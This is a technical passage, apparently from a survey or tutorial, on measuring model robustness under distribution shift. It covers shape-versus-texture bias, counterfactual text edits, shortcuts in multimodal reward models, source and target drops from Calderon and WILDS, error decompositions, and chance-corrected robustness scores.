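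SIN differs from IN in at least two ways. It makes texture useless as a cue, and it exposes the network to a much greater variety of surfaces. A grid with only IN and SIN cannot separate these effects, so Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, added more training conditions. Some used edge maps, which are line drawings of the objects that keep the shape and discard the texture. They worked with 20 ImageNet classes and a smaller network, ResNet-18. Except for the baseline, each network trained on its own kind of image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All of them scored about 87% on ordinary test photographs, but they differed elsewhere:

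| Training images | Shape choices on 100 conflict images | Texture choices | Accuracy on corrupted photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (IN) | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs (SIN) | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

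Training on edge maps produced more shape choices than SIN but lower accuracy on corrupted photographs than ordinary training. Repainting the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost 10 points. Blending the repainted edge maps with photographs restored natural texture, gave the highest accuracy, and cut the number of shape choices from 55 to 22. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that repainting helps because it varies the training images, making it a strong form of data augmentation, and that shape bias is a by-product.

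They repeated the comparison with 200 classes and with three other architectures. Each time, the network trained on edge maps and then repainted photographs made more shape choices than the SIN network and was less accurate on corrupted images. Gavrikov and Keuper's results are also evidence against a general link between shape bias and robustness. Among their 48 networks, those with more shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and shape bias did not consistently predict accuracy on the other tests.

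### Original and revised text

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, built their shifted condition from counterfactual examples. For sentiment analysis, paid workers edited positive film reviews to make them negative and the reverse. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model on original reviews, revised reviews or both, and tested every model on both kinds. The results below are for a linear classifier (a support vector machine, or SVM), a small neural network trained from scratch (a Bi-LSTM) and BERT. Each pair gives accuracy on original and then revised reviews, in percent:

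| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 3,400 original and revised | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

Unlike the ImageNet grid, this one shows failures in both directions. The SVM trained on original reviews does little better than guessing on revised ones, and the SVM trained on revised reviews scores only 58.3% on the originals. Both fail because an edit changes the label but leaves most of the words in place. If "horror" appears mainly in negative reviews, it appears mainly in positive ones after editing. The revised reviews therefore reverse many cues instead of making them uninformative, and a model trained on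 them alone learns the reversed cues. Combining the two sets cancels these cues out.

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to predict the label from the unedited words alone. They trained models on the original reviews with the edited passages deleted, then tested them on complete reviews. The remaining words are compatible with either label, but the SVM reached 57.8% accuracy and the Bi-LSTM 60.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 49.2%. It also lost much less accuracy than the other models when trained on original reviews and tested on revised ones, or the reverse, perhaps because pretraining on a large body of text had made it rely less on cues in the unedited words.

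The table also shows why training sizes must match. The combined set is twice as large as the set of 1,700 original reviews, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of the revised reviews from the effect of more data. In that comparison, the SVM trained on the combined set does better on both tests, rising from 80.0% to 83.7% on original reviews and from 51.0% to 87.3% on revised ones. Compared with training on 3,400 original reviews, training on the combined set lowers the SVM's score by 1.4 points on original reviews and raises it by 33.0 on revised ones. BERT's score falls by 1.7 points on original reviews and rises by 9.0 on revised ones. Collecting more original reviews does not have the same effect, since BERT trained on 19,000 of them scored 88.3% on revised reviews, well below the 95.1% it reached with the 3,400 combined reviews.

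For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues made two shifted conditions from SNLI pairs. In one, workers rewrote the premise and kept the hypothesis. In the other, they rewrote the hypothesis and kept the premise. BERT's accuracy, in percent, was:

| Training pairs | Original test | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1,670) | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| Revised premises (3,300) | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
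| Revised hypotheses (3,300) | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Both revised sets (6,600) | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Original and both revised sets (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Original (8,300) | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Original (500,000) | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The two kinds of revision have different effects because the main cue lies in the hypothesis. When the premise changes and the hypothesis stays, the same hypothesis appears with different labels and its wording becomes misleading. A Bi-LSTM trained on only the hypotheses from all 500,000 original pairs scored 69.0% on the original test set, 15.4% on the pairs with revised premises and 53.2% on those with revised hypotheses. Always choosing the most common label would have given about 35% on each. Workers evidently repeat some of the same wording habits when they write new hypotheses. This probably explains why BERT trained on revised hypotheses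 did nearly as well on the original pairs as BERT trained on originals, but scored only 47.4% on pairs with revised premises.

With training sets of equal size, including the revised pairs lowered BERT's score by 4.3 points on the original test and raised it by 20.0 points on revised premises. Training on all 500,000 original pairs gave higher scores than training on the combined set on the original test and on revised hypotheses, but scores about 10 points lower on revised premises. If revised hypotheses had been the only shifted condition, the results might have suggested that more ordinary data was enough.

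A model trained on both original and edited text might also learn to recognise edited text and apply a different rule to it. It would then do well on both tests while still relying on the old cues whenever a text looked unedited. Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original from revised examples. BERT correctly classified 77.3% of film reviews, compared with 50% by guessing, so the reviews carry traces of the editing. For NLI, it scored 64.8% on revised premises and 69.7% on revised hypotheses, close to the 66.7% from always choosing the larger class.

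A model that can recognise edited reviews may not use that ability when it predicts sentiment. With equal amounts of training data, BERT trained on the combined reviews also did better than BERT trained on the original reviews alone on sources that contain no edited text, scoring 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on Twitter posts and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. Recognising edited text cannot explain these gains, although later studies have questioned how widely the benefits of counterfactual data extend.

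### A larger grid from reward models

When researchers have several datasets for the same task, each can be the standard condition for the model trained on it and a shifted condition for the other models. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, did this with reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They trained one model on each of three preference datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, and tested each model on all three. In the resulting grid, the three diagonal cells are in-distribution, meaning that the training and test examples come from the same dataset, and the other six are out-of-distribution.

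Average accuracy was 91.4% on the diagonal and 68.1% off it. Each collection supplies one test on the diagonal and two off it, so all three carry equal weight in both averages, and a harder test set is unlikely to explain the gap of about 23 points. Individual results varied widely. The model trained on POVID got all of its own test pairs right but scored 47.8%, which is below chance, on one of the other collections. The model trained on VLFeedback transferred better but still lost 18.1 points on RLHF-V.

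Li and colleagues found that models trained and tested on the same collection could usually judge image descriptions from the text alone, even though the task should require the image. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on the diagonal by only 1.2 points on average. Removing them only at test time, from models trained with images, lowered it by 2.8 points. Li and colleagues call this reliance on the text a text-only shortcut.

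The shortcut differs between collections. POVID makes its worse answers by inserting false details into good ones, so irrelevant extra description signals a bad answer. Length is also a cue. The better answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for long answers helps on RLHF-V and hurts on POVID. The text-only models remained accurate even on test sets that Li and colleagues had balanced for length, so length is not the whole explanation.

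Li and colleagues then split the out-of-distribution test pairs by whether a text-only model got them right. The ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs it got wrong than on those it got right. Some of those pairs may be hard for any model, so the figure probably overstates the effect of the shortcut.

Their debiasing method trains a text-only model alongside the main one and multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by a weight:

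weight = L_text / (L_main + L_text)

Here L_text and L_main are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only model is confidently right about a pair, its loss might be 0.1 while the main model's is 0.3, and the weight is 0.25. If the text misleads it, its loss might be 2.0 while the main model's is 0.5, and the weight rises to 0.8. LfF weights its examples the same way, but uses a deliberately biased model instead of the text-only model that Li and colleagues use.

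Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while the diagonal average fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. With the same method, two smaller models gained 6.4 and 6.8 points out of distribution. In a more practical test, the reward models had to choose the best of 64 answers from a model that answers questions about images. On one benchmark, selection by the ordinary reward model trained on POVID gave a score of 69.6, lower than the 73.3 obtained without selection. With the new method, the score was 73.8.

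### Adding the debiasing method as a third factor

To judge a method, researchers repeat the grid with and without it. This makes eight cells, one for each combination of training data, test data and training procedure. The effect of the method when it trains on standard data is:

effect = (ST with method − ST without) − (SS with method − SS without)

We subtract the second bracket because some changes improve a model on all the test data. If longer training raises both SS and ST by 3 points, the effect is zero, because the model has improved without relying less on the cue. This calculation is called a difference in differences. In Li and colleagues' grid, using the off-diagonal average as ST and the diagonal average as SS, it gives 10.4 − (−1.2) = 11.6 points.

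The effect can be rearranged as the source drop without the method minus the source drop with it, so a loss on standard data counts as an improvement. In the toy example, residual fitting raises ST from 50% to 85% and lowers SS from 95% to 85%, so its effect is 35 − (−10) = 45 points. A method that makes the model guess at random would leave ST at 50% and lower SS from 95% to 50%, so its effect would be 0 − (−45), also 45 points. Anyone who reports this number should also give both brackets.

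Even a rise in ST may have little to do with the cue. Many debiasing methods change the loss or alter the training examples, and this can act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely and often improves accuracy on new data of any kind. Applying the method to training data without the bias is a useful control. If the method works only by suppressing the cue, accuracy should stay about the same, because there is nothing to suppress. In the toy example, a model trained on the shifted data already follows shape, so residual fitting should leave TT at 85%. If a method raises ST by 5 points and TT by 4, most of its benefit probably does not come from suppressing the cue.

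Published results include all three possible outcomes. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) reports that EnD, a debiasing penalty, did no harm when the training data were unbiased. A version that guesses the cue labels also kept the baseline's accuracy when its guesses were wrong, but the researchers had chosen its hyperparameters on unbiased validation data.

Besides LfF's poor result on unbiased Colored MNIST, Kuang and colleagues found that all four existing methods they tested scored below ERM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with image corruptions that were unrelated to the labels. ERM scored 67.9%, and the methods scored between 52.0% and 58.6%. Such a loss is a negative change, so subtracting it from a method's gain on biased data would make the method look better than it is. The control is therefore more useful as a separate result.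 It is especially relevant to Li and colleagues' method, which shares LfF's weighting formula.

*Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a method that predicts which training images contradict the cue and mixes them with images that follow it. On ordinary CIFAR-10, which has no known bias, the method reached 94.02% accuracy, compared with 92.94% for ERM. The researchers present this gain as an advantage, because a developer could use the method without knowing whether the data are biased. The gain also suggests that mixing images helps for reasons unrelated to the cue, although CIFAR-10 could contain unidentified biases.

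A related control keeps the biased data but replaces the method's key information with noise. When the same researchers sorted the images at random before mixing them, the method still beat ERM on CIFAR-10 with a corruption cue. At a bias of 95%, accuracy was 50.3% with random sorting, 64.6% with the method's own sorting and 66.3% with perfect sorting. Identifying the biased images therefore added about 14 points, and the rest of the gain over ERM did not depend on it.

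Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, obtained a less favourable result for HINT, which trains a VQA model to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 48.2% with human annotations, and to 48.1% with random regions instead. On the ordinary VQA data, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, it lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% with human annotations and to 59.5% with random regions. The gain on VQA-CP therefore did not depend on directing the model to the right part of the picture.

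## Separating a harder test set from a failure to generalise

The source drop, SS − ST, compares one model's accuracy on two different test sets. It is large when the model relied on a cue that no longer helps, but also when the shifted test set is harder for every model. Blurry scans from a new hospital, for example, lower accuracy even for a model trained on that hospital's own scans. The accuracy of a model trained on the shifted data, TT, helps to tell these cases apart. Adding and subtracting TT gives:

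SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

The target drop compares two models on the same test set, so the difficulty of that set affects both. The in-domain difference compares two models, each tested on the kind of data it was trained on. It doesn't involve ST, so it doesn't measure how well either model transfers.

In the toy example with uninformative colour, the source drop of 45 points consists of a target drop of 35 points and an in-domain difference of 10. No debiasing method can recover those 10 points on the shifted test, because the best cue left there is shape, which is less reliable than colour was in the standard data.

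The same subtraction works for results from the earlier sections (accuracies in percent, differences in points):

| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet to Stylized-ImageNet | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 62.6 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet to ImageNet | 79.0 | 82.6 | 92.9 | −3.6 | 10.3 | −13.9 |
| BagNet-9, ImageNet to Stylized-ImageNet | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 68.6 | 8.6 | 60.0 |
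| VQA, original to balanced | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 6.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| BERT, original to revised film reviews | 87.4 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 5.2 | 8.6 | −3.4 |

When ResNet-50 is trained on ordinary photographs, most of its fall in accuracy on repainted ones remains after allowing for their difficulty. When it is trained on repainted photographs, it scores 3.6 points higher on ordinary photographs than on repainted ones, but 10.3 points lower than a network trained on ordinary photographs. This shortfall arises because the network trained on repainted images cannot use texture, which is a helpful cue in ordinary photographs, so it is not a sign of reliance on texture. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the network trained on repainted images started from ImageNet weights.

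BagNet-9's target drop is only 8.6 points because it can barely learn the repainted images even when it trains on them, so it has little accuracy to lose. The small drop therefore doesn't show that it is robust. On VQA, the in-domain difference accounts for about two thirds of the fall. The revised film reviews, by contrast, are slightly easier for BERT than the originals, so the source drop understates its failure to generalise.

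### Source and target drops in seven language tasks

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in over 14,000 shifts between domains of text, using 21 models. Their seven tasks include sentiment analysis, NLI, question answering and summarisation. Each task has five or six domains, such as reviews of books, software and airlines, with the same number of training examples per domain. Any domain can therefore be the source, which supplies the training data, or the target.

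The signs of the two drops define four scenarios. Calderon and colleagues illustrate them with three invented domains, A, B and C, on which models score 90, 80 and 70 when they train and test on the same domain:

| Scenario | Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed | A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved | C to A | 70 | 80 | 90 | −10 | 10 |
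| No Challenge | B to A | 80 | 95 | 90 | −15 | −5 |

In the Observed scenario, accuracy falls, but the model does better than one trained on the target domain. In the Unobserved scenario, accuracy rises because the target domain is easier, but a model trained there would do even better. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs and tested on ordinary ones is an example of the Unobserved scenario.

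When every domain serves as both source and target, the source and target drops have the same average, because each shift to a harder domain is matched by one to an easier domain. In the invented example, both drops average 2.5 points over all six shifts, but over the three shifts to a harder domain, the source drop averages 15 points and the target drop 1.7. Researchers who test only on challenge sets, which they write to be difficult, also measure mostly shifts to harder data, so their source drops are likely to be larger than their target drops.

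Among models fine-tuned on examples of the task, the Classic scenario was the most common. It made up more than half of the shifts in most tasks, whereas randomly ordering the three accuracies would produce it a third of the time. The Observed scenario was less frequent but appeared in half of the tasks. When a model's accuracy fell, it therefore usually also scored below the model trained on the target domain.

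The size of the fall is another matter. Calderon and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in each drop the in-domain difference could explain (the R² statistic), averaged over the fine-tuned models:

| Task | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 34% | 8% |
| NLI | 83% | 6% |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 27% | 12% |
| Question answering | 75% | 14% |
| Question generation | 96% | 2% |
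| Summarisation | 95% | 58% |
| Title generation | 92% | 60% |

They conclude that a large source drop often reflects a harder domain. But the percentages do not measure how many drops have this cause. The source drop includes the in-domain difference by definition, so the two are related partly by arithmetic. If every shift had a target drop of 20 points, the in-domain difference would explain 100% of the variation in source drops, even though every model would have a serious problem generalising. The high percentages show that the target drop varied little from shift to shift.

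The average drop also differed greatly between tasks. RoBERTa-large lost an average of 0.3 points in question answering and 1.5 in NLI when it was tested on another domain. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model must judge the opinion about each feature of a product, its F1 score fell from 73.3 to 49.4. This is also the task in which the in-domain difference explained the smallest share of the source drop.

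Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, and prefer the target drop if only one is available. Their argument rests on an identity. When source and target domains come from the same pool, SS and TT have the same variance, and so:

Var(source drop) − Var(target drop) = 2 × [Cov(TT, ST) − Cov(SS, ST)]

The target drop therefore varies less than the source drop whenever ST correlates more strongly with the difficulty of the test domain than with the model's accuracy on its source domain. This held in all seven tasks. In NLI, the standard deviation was 3.1 points for the source drop and 1.3 for the target drop, so a study with only a few shifts would estimate the average loss more precisely from the target drop. The largest target drop can still exceed the largest source drop, as it did in sentiment analysis (17.1 points against 13.2).

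The target drop also doesn't remove every difference between test sets. In the main question-answering experiment, 20% of the questions in each domain had no answer. When Calderon and colleagues let this share vary from 5% to 40%, RoBERTa-large's worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. A model trained on the target domain also learns how often questions there have no answer, which gives it an advantage unrelated to the text, so label proportions need to match even when TT is available.

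### Prompted models

A language model can also do a task from a prompt, without further training. Calderon and colleagues prompted such models with an instruction, four worked examples and a test item, and treated the domain of the examples as the training domain. For SS, the examples and the test item came from the source domain. For ST, the examples came from the source domain and the test item from the target domain. For TT, both came from the target domain. The model's weights were the same in all three cells.

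The average drops were mostly smaller for prompted models than for fine-tuned ones, and all four scenarios were common. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, GPT-4 scored far lower than the best fine-tuned model within domains (51.0 against 74.4) but slightly higher across them (47.9 against 47.2).

A source drop can be very misleading, as with GPT-3.5 in the same task. Its worst source drop was 37.0 points, but its worst target drop was 2.4, so at least 34.6 of the 37.0 points were in-domain difference. Examples from the target domain would have raised its score by at most 2.4 points.

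Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently to examples. For any prompted model, a small target drop shows only that the domain of the examples matters little. The model may still rely on a biased cue from pretraining in all three cells, which would lower TT along with ST.

### Five references for in-distribution accuracy

Training a second model on the shifted condition requires many labelled examples from it, and often they don't exist. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, faced this problem when they assembled a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts, such as new hospitals, new cameras and new users. They describe five ways to obtain an in-distribution accuracy to set against ST:

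| Reference | How to obtain it | What it controls | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Train and test on shifted data | Difficulty of the test set | Needs as much shifted training data as standard data |
| Mixed-to-test | Train on a mixture, test on shifted data | Difficulty of the test set | Needs some shifted data, and may be too low because the model must fit both conditions |
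| Train-to-train | Train and test on standard data | The model, which is the same in both tests | Ignores differences in difficulty |
| Average | Compare average accuracy with the worst group's | The model | Ignores the possibility that a group is hard in itself |
| Random split | Pool all the data and divide them at random | Size of the training set | Changes the test set as well as the training set |

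The test-to-test comparison uses TT as its reference and gives the target drop. The train-to-train comparison uses SS and gives the source drop. Koh and colleagues prefer references that keep the shifted test set, but none of their ten datasets had enough shifted data for a fair test-to-test comparison, so they used mixed-to-test where they could.

The choice of reference score can halve or nearly double the measured gap. In GlobalWheat, a model trained on photographs of European fields must find the heads of wheat plants in North America and Australia. It scored 77.1% on new European images and 51.2% on the shifted test set. Koh and colleagues then moved half of the shifted images into the training set, in place of European ones, and tested on the other half. The model trained on this mix scored 63.3% there, and the original model scored 49.6%. The original model's gap on that half is 27.5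 points when compared with its own score on European images, and 13.7 points when compared with the mixed model's score.

Results from individual sites show both effects. In one set of photographs from Kansas, accuracy rose from 48.9% to 73.3% with the mixed training data, so the images were not especially hard. In a set from Maricopa, in the south-western United States, it rose from 17.9% to only 48.9%. Koh and colleagues attribute the remaining difficulty to strong contrast and to wheat heads hidden under leaves.

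Camelyon17's task is to detect tumours in images of tissue. Accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the three training hospitals and 70.3% on images from another hospital. Adding one of that hospital's ten slides to the training set gave 82.9% on the other nine, compared with 71.0% without it, so at least some of the fall is a failure to generalise. The difference of 11.9 points is probably too low an estimate of the target drop, because one slide is a small sample of the new hospital. It is also imprecise, because accuracy varied widely between the ten runs of each model (standard deviations of 9.8 and 6.3 points).

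A train-to-train reference can also make the gap look too small. In RxRx1, a model classifies images of cells by the genetic treatment they received, and is tested on new batches of experiments. The model trained without the new batches scored 29.9% on them. That is 6.0 points below the train-to-train reference of 35.9%, but 9.9 points below the mixed-to-test reference of 39.8%. The standard test set contained a slightly higher proportion of a cell type that was difficult for the model. Train-to-train is a reasonable choice when there are many domains and the researchers assign them to training and testing at random, because neither set should then be much harder. This is the case for the camera traps in iWildCam, where the F1 score was 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones.

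Comparing a group's accuracy with the average needs more caution, because some groups are harder to classify whatever the training data. In CivilComments, a model that detected toxic comments was right 92.2% of the time on average but 56.0% of the time on its worst group. That gap may come from a biased cue, or the group may simply be harder. Koh and colleagues found a harder group in New York police records, using a model that predicted whether officers would find an illegal weapon on a person they had stopped. At a threshold that caught 60% of the weapons, 22.4% of the people the model flagged in Manhattan had one, but only 7.5% of those it flagged in the Bronx. A model trained on the same number of stops, all from the Bronx, did no better there, at 7.4%. The target drop was about zero, so there was no failure to generalise to the Bronx for a better method to correct.

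They also ran a full test-to-test comparison on a dataset they left out of the benchmark. The task was to predict where the protein MAX binds to DNA, and the shift was from other cell types to liver. Average precision was 68.3 for SS, 45.0 for ST and 57.6 for TT. The source drop of 23.3 points therefore divides into a target drop of 12.6 and an in-domain difference of 10.7. The in-domain difference is consistent with the liver measurements being noisier than most of the others.

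### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the source drop in another way, which requires no model trained on the shifted data. They separate the effect of meeting different inputs from the effect of a changed relation between input and label. A direct comparison of that relation is possible only for inputs that occur in both conditions, so they construct a shared distribution that gives most weight to such inputs. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the standard and shifted data, its weight is:

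s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Let r_S(x) be the model's error rate on input x when labels follow the standard relation, and r_T(x) its error rate when they follow the shifted one. The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

1. the average of r_S over shared inputs, minus its average over standard inputs;
2. the average of r_T − r_S over shared inputs;
3. the average of r_T over shifted inputs, minus its average over shared inputs.

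Terms 1 and 3 measure the change in inputs. Term 1 is large when hard but familiar inputs become more common, and term 3 is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. Term 2 measures the change in the relation between inputs and labels.

The toy example allows an exact calculation for the model that follows colour. Colour and shape disagree in 18.5% of the standard images, 50% of the shifted images and, by the formula above, 30.4% of the shared distribution. The error rates are:

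| | Colour and shape agree | They disagree | Average over shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard relation (r_S) | 0.9% | 23.0% | 7.6% |
| Shifted relation (r_T) | 15.0% | 85.0% | 36.2% |

The model's error starts at 5.0% on the standard data. It rises to 7.6% because disagreements become more common, to 36.2% because colour stops predicting the label, and to 50% because disagreements become more common still. Cai and colleagues' terms are therefore 2.6, 28.6 and 13.8 points. They add up to 45, as before, but do not match the earlier division into 35 and 10, which depends on how well another model could do on the shifted data. Because the terms concern only the model under test, we cannot tell from them whether the shifted task is harder for every model.

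With real data, p(x) and q(x) are unknown, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell standard inputs from shifted ones and use its probabilities as weights. If the two samples are the same size, each standard example is weighted in proportion to the probability that it came from the shifted data, and each shifted example in proportion to the probability that it came from the standard data. This gives the most weight to examples that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either set.

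In one test, Cai and colleagues used a model that predicts from census records whether a person has a job. They trained it on West Virginia data that left out education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, so most of the loss came from a change in the relation between the recorded features and employment. People in Maryland have more education on average, so two people with the same record had different chances of employment in the two states. When Cai and colleagues added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, it reached 70% in Maryland without any Maryland training data.

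Other shifts needed different remedies. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under lost 17.4 points when tested on the general population. Term 3 accounted for 17.2 of those points, so the model needed data on older people. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

The terms can also show why a method fails. Domain-adversarial training (DANN) trains a network to extract features that look alike in standard and shifted data. Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to the features of two networks that classify satellite images, one trained with ERM and one with DANN. With ERM, changes in the features accounted for 7.4 points of lost accuracy, and changes in their relation to the label accounted for almost none. With DANN, changes in the features accounted for 1.7 points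 and changes in their relation to the label for 5.3. DANN had made the features more alike, as intended, but the same features now indicated different labels in the two datasets, and accuracy on the shifted images did not improve.

The decomposition requires some overlap between the two sets of inputs. It also applies only to measures that average over single examples, which excludes F1 and worst-group accuracy. What counts as a change in the relation depends on which features the data contain, as the missing information on education shows. This last limit also affects *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk* (2026), which proposes a similar sequence of checks for models that score borrowers. It tests first whether a different mix of borrowers explains the loss, then whether a shift in their characteristics does, and attributes only the remaining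 gap to the model. An unrecorded change among the borrowers would therefore also be attributed to the model.

Other recent work aims for a more detailed breakdown than two or three totals. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first splits the performance loss into parts due to changed inputs and changed outcomes, then searches for subgroups with a large loss, which a small average can hide. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of features that accounts for a changed relation between inputs and labels.

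### When the shifted-trained model is a poor reference

TT is only as good as the model that produces it. A common fault is a shortage of shifted training data. In the NLI experiment with rewritten premises, BERT scored 66.3% on the revised pairs after training on 3,300 of them. Comparing it with BERT trained on 1,670 original pairs, and then with BERT trained on 500,000, gives very different results:

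| Original training pairs | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 | 72.2 | 39.7 | 66.3 | 32.5 | 26.6 | 5.9 |
| 500,000 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 36.1 | 12.0 | 24.1 |

The test sets are the same in both rows, and most of the 24.1 points come from the extra original data, so the second row is not evidence that the revised pairs are much harder. With a larger set of revised pairs, TT would probably rise, and the target drop would rise with it.

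TT can also be too high. With the reversed cue in the toy example, the shifted-trained model learns to use the reversed colours and the target drop is 80 points, although a model that ignored colour would improve on ST by only 75. The shifted-trained model may also have an easier task in other ways. For JUND, another DNA-binding protein, Koh and colleagues' average scores over several cell types were 54.1 for SS, 42.9 for ST and 62.4 for TT. The models behind TT each learned a single cell type, while the others had to fit several at once and did so poorly. Some of the 19.5-point target drop therefore comes from fitting several cell types together, and better generalisation to a new cell type would not remove it.

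A negative target drop needs the same scrutiny, because it can mean that the standard-trained model generalises well or that the reference is weak. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on graduate-level mathematics, which may fail to learn even the elementary steps because the problems are too hard. A model trained on elementary problems could then do better on the easiest graduate-level ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports a real case. It trained a separate correction on each of three datasets to adjust the confidence that language models express, then tested each correction on all three. Some corrections trained on another dataset beat the one trained on the test domain. This happened when the models' confidence in the test domain was only slightly off, so the correction trained there had little to learn from.

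A comparison of several debiasing methods should use the same TT, taken from ordinary training, for all of them. If TT were measured separately for each method, a method that reduced every model to guessing would have a target drop of zero. Against the fixed reference of 85% in the toy example, its target drop would be 35 points, the same as with no debiasing.

Researchers can also divide a model's result on the shifted data by the target-trained model's result. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) does this with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. On YouTube text, a model trained on news had a perplexity of 244.6 and the same kind of model trained on YouTube text had 184.4, a ratio of 1.33. The ratio accounts for the difficulty of YouTube text, but if the YouTube model is poorly trained, the ratio will be closer to 1 and the news model will look more robust than it is.

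## Turning accuracies into a robustness score

Researchers often combine a model's standard and shifted accuracies into a single robustness score, which makes methods easier to rank. However, different scores can rank the same models differently, and some scores improve when a model gets worse. The simplest ones need only SS and ST:

- absolute drop = SS − ST
- relative drop = (SS − ST) / SS
- ratio = ST / SS = 1 − relative drop

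The absolute drop is another name for the source drop. The relative drop is one minus the ratio, so a ratio of 0.80 is a relative drop of 20%. Unlike the target drop, these scores don't account for the shifted test being harder, but researchers who have TT can use it in place of SS in all three formulas.

### Points, percentages and errors

Suppose that researchers test two models on data with so many classes that guessing would score close to zero (accuracies in percent, absolute drops in points):

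| Model | SS | ST | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 18 | 20% | 0.80 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25% | 0.75 |

Model B looks more robust by absolute drop, and model A by relative drop. Both calculations are correct. The absolute drop gives the number of extra errors per 100 inputs, which matters most if every error takes the same effort to fix. The relative drop divides the loss in accuracy by the model's accuracy on the standard data. Neither is a reason to use model B, which is right on only 45% of the shifted data, compared with 72% for model A.

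Dividing by the error rate instead of the accuracy changes the ranking again. Model A's error rate rises from 10% to 28%, a factor of 2.8, while model B's rises from 40% to 55%, a factor of about 1.4. An accurate model makes few errors on standard data, so even a modest drop in accuracy is a large relative increase in errors. Anyone who reports a relative change therefore needs to state what they divided by.

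The score also depends on whether ratios or accuracies are averaged. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 45% on one dataset and stays at 20% on another, its two ratios are 0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.75. Averaging the accuracies first gives 55% and 32.5%, and a ratio of 0.59. Averaging the ratios gives both datasets equal influence, even though the model barely works on the second.

### Correcting for chance

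In the toy example with uninformative colour, the colour model falls from 95% to 50%. Its relative drop is 47%, so it seems to keep more than half of its accuracy. But there are only two labels, and guessing would also score 50%, so the model has lost everything it had learned. A chance-corrected drop counts only the accuracy above the chance level c:

corrected drop = (SS − ST) / (SS − c)

For the colour model this is 45/45, or 100%. The correction can also reverse a ranking, as it does for these two models on a two-class test:

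| Model | SS | ST | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 | 75 | 15 | 16.7% | 37.5% |
| D | 60 | 55 | 5 | 8.3% | 50% |

Model D has the smaller absolute and relative drops, but it lost 5 of its 10 points above chance, while Model C lost 15 of its 40.

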